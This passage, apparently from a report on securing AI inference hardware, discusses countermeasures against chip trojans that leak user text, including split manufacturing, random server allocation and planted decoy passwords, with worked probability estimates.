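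The suppliers also have to be independent. Switching brands doesn't remove a trojan if it was added at a factory or in a type of memory that both brands use. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) lists split manufacturing as one countermeasure. One factory makes the transistors and another adds some of the wiring, so neither has the complete design. This makes it harder for a foundry to know where to put a trojan, but does nothing about one in the original design.

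Giving sensitive users their own machines keeps their text out of other customers' batches but makes these users easier to target. Allocating servers at random can reduce this risk. If a ministry orders ten servers in its own name, an attacker who intercepts the shipment can alter all ten. If it instead takes ten at random from a provider's large general stock, of which 1% are compromised, there is about a 90% chance that none of the ten will be compromised.

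Apple already allocates individual requests at random. The outside research described earlier covered Apple's software and protocols, so it didn't measure how much this would reduce theft by a trojan in an accelerator. Random allocation of either kind doesn't help if every chip is compromised.

Decoys could reveal a leak that technical checks have missed. The operator plants invented conversations containing, for example, a password for an account that no real person uses. Anyone who tries to log in with it must have got it from the planted text. If each machine receives a different password, the operator can also tell which machine the text came from. Security teams have long used fake passwords and documents in this way against ordinary hackers.

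The number of decoys needed depends on how many of the stolen passwords the spy tries. A trojan that leaks a random 6% of requests has a 95% chance of taking at least one of 50 decoys. If the spy tries only one in ten stolen passwords, the operator needs about 500 decoys for a 95% chance that the spy tries to log in with one. A trojan that selects requests containing passwords would take decoys more often, so decoys are most useful against leaks of the small, valuable secrets that replay can miss.

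A login with a decoy password wouldn't prove that a chip leaked it, because an employee or a hacker might have read the same conversation in a log. The operator could narrow down the source by sending some decoys through a service that keeps no logs and encrypts everything outside the processors. Decoys also work only if the spy acts on them, and an intelligence service reading a minister's drafts might never try a password.
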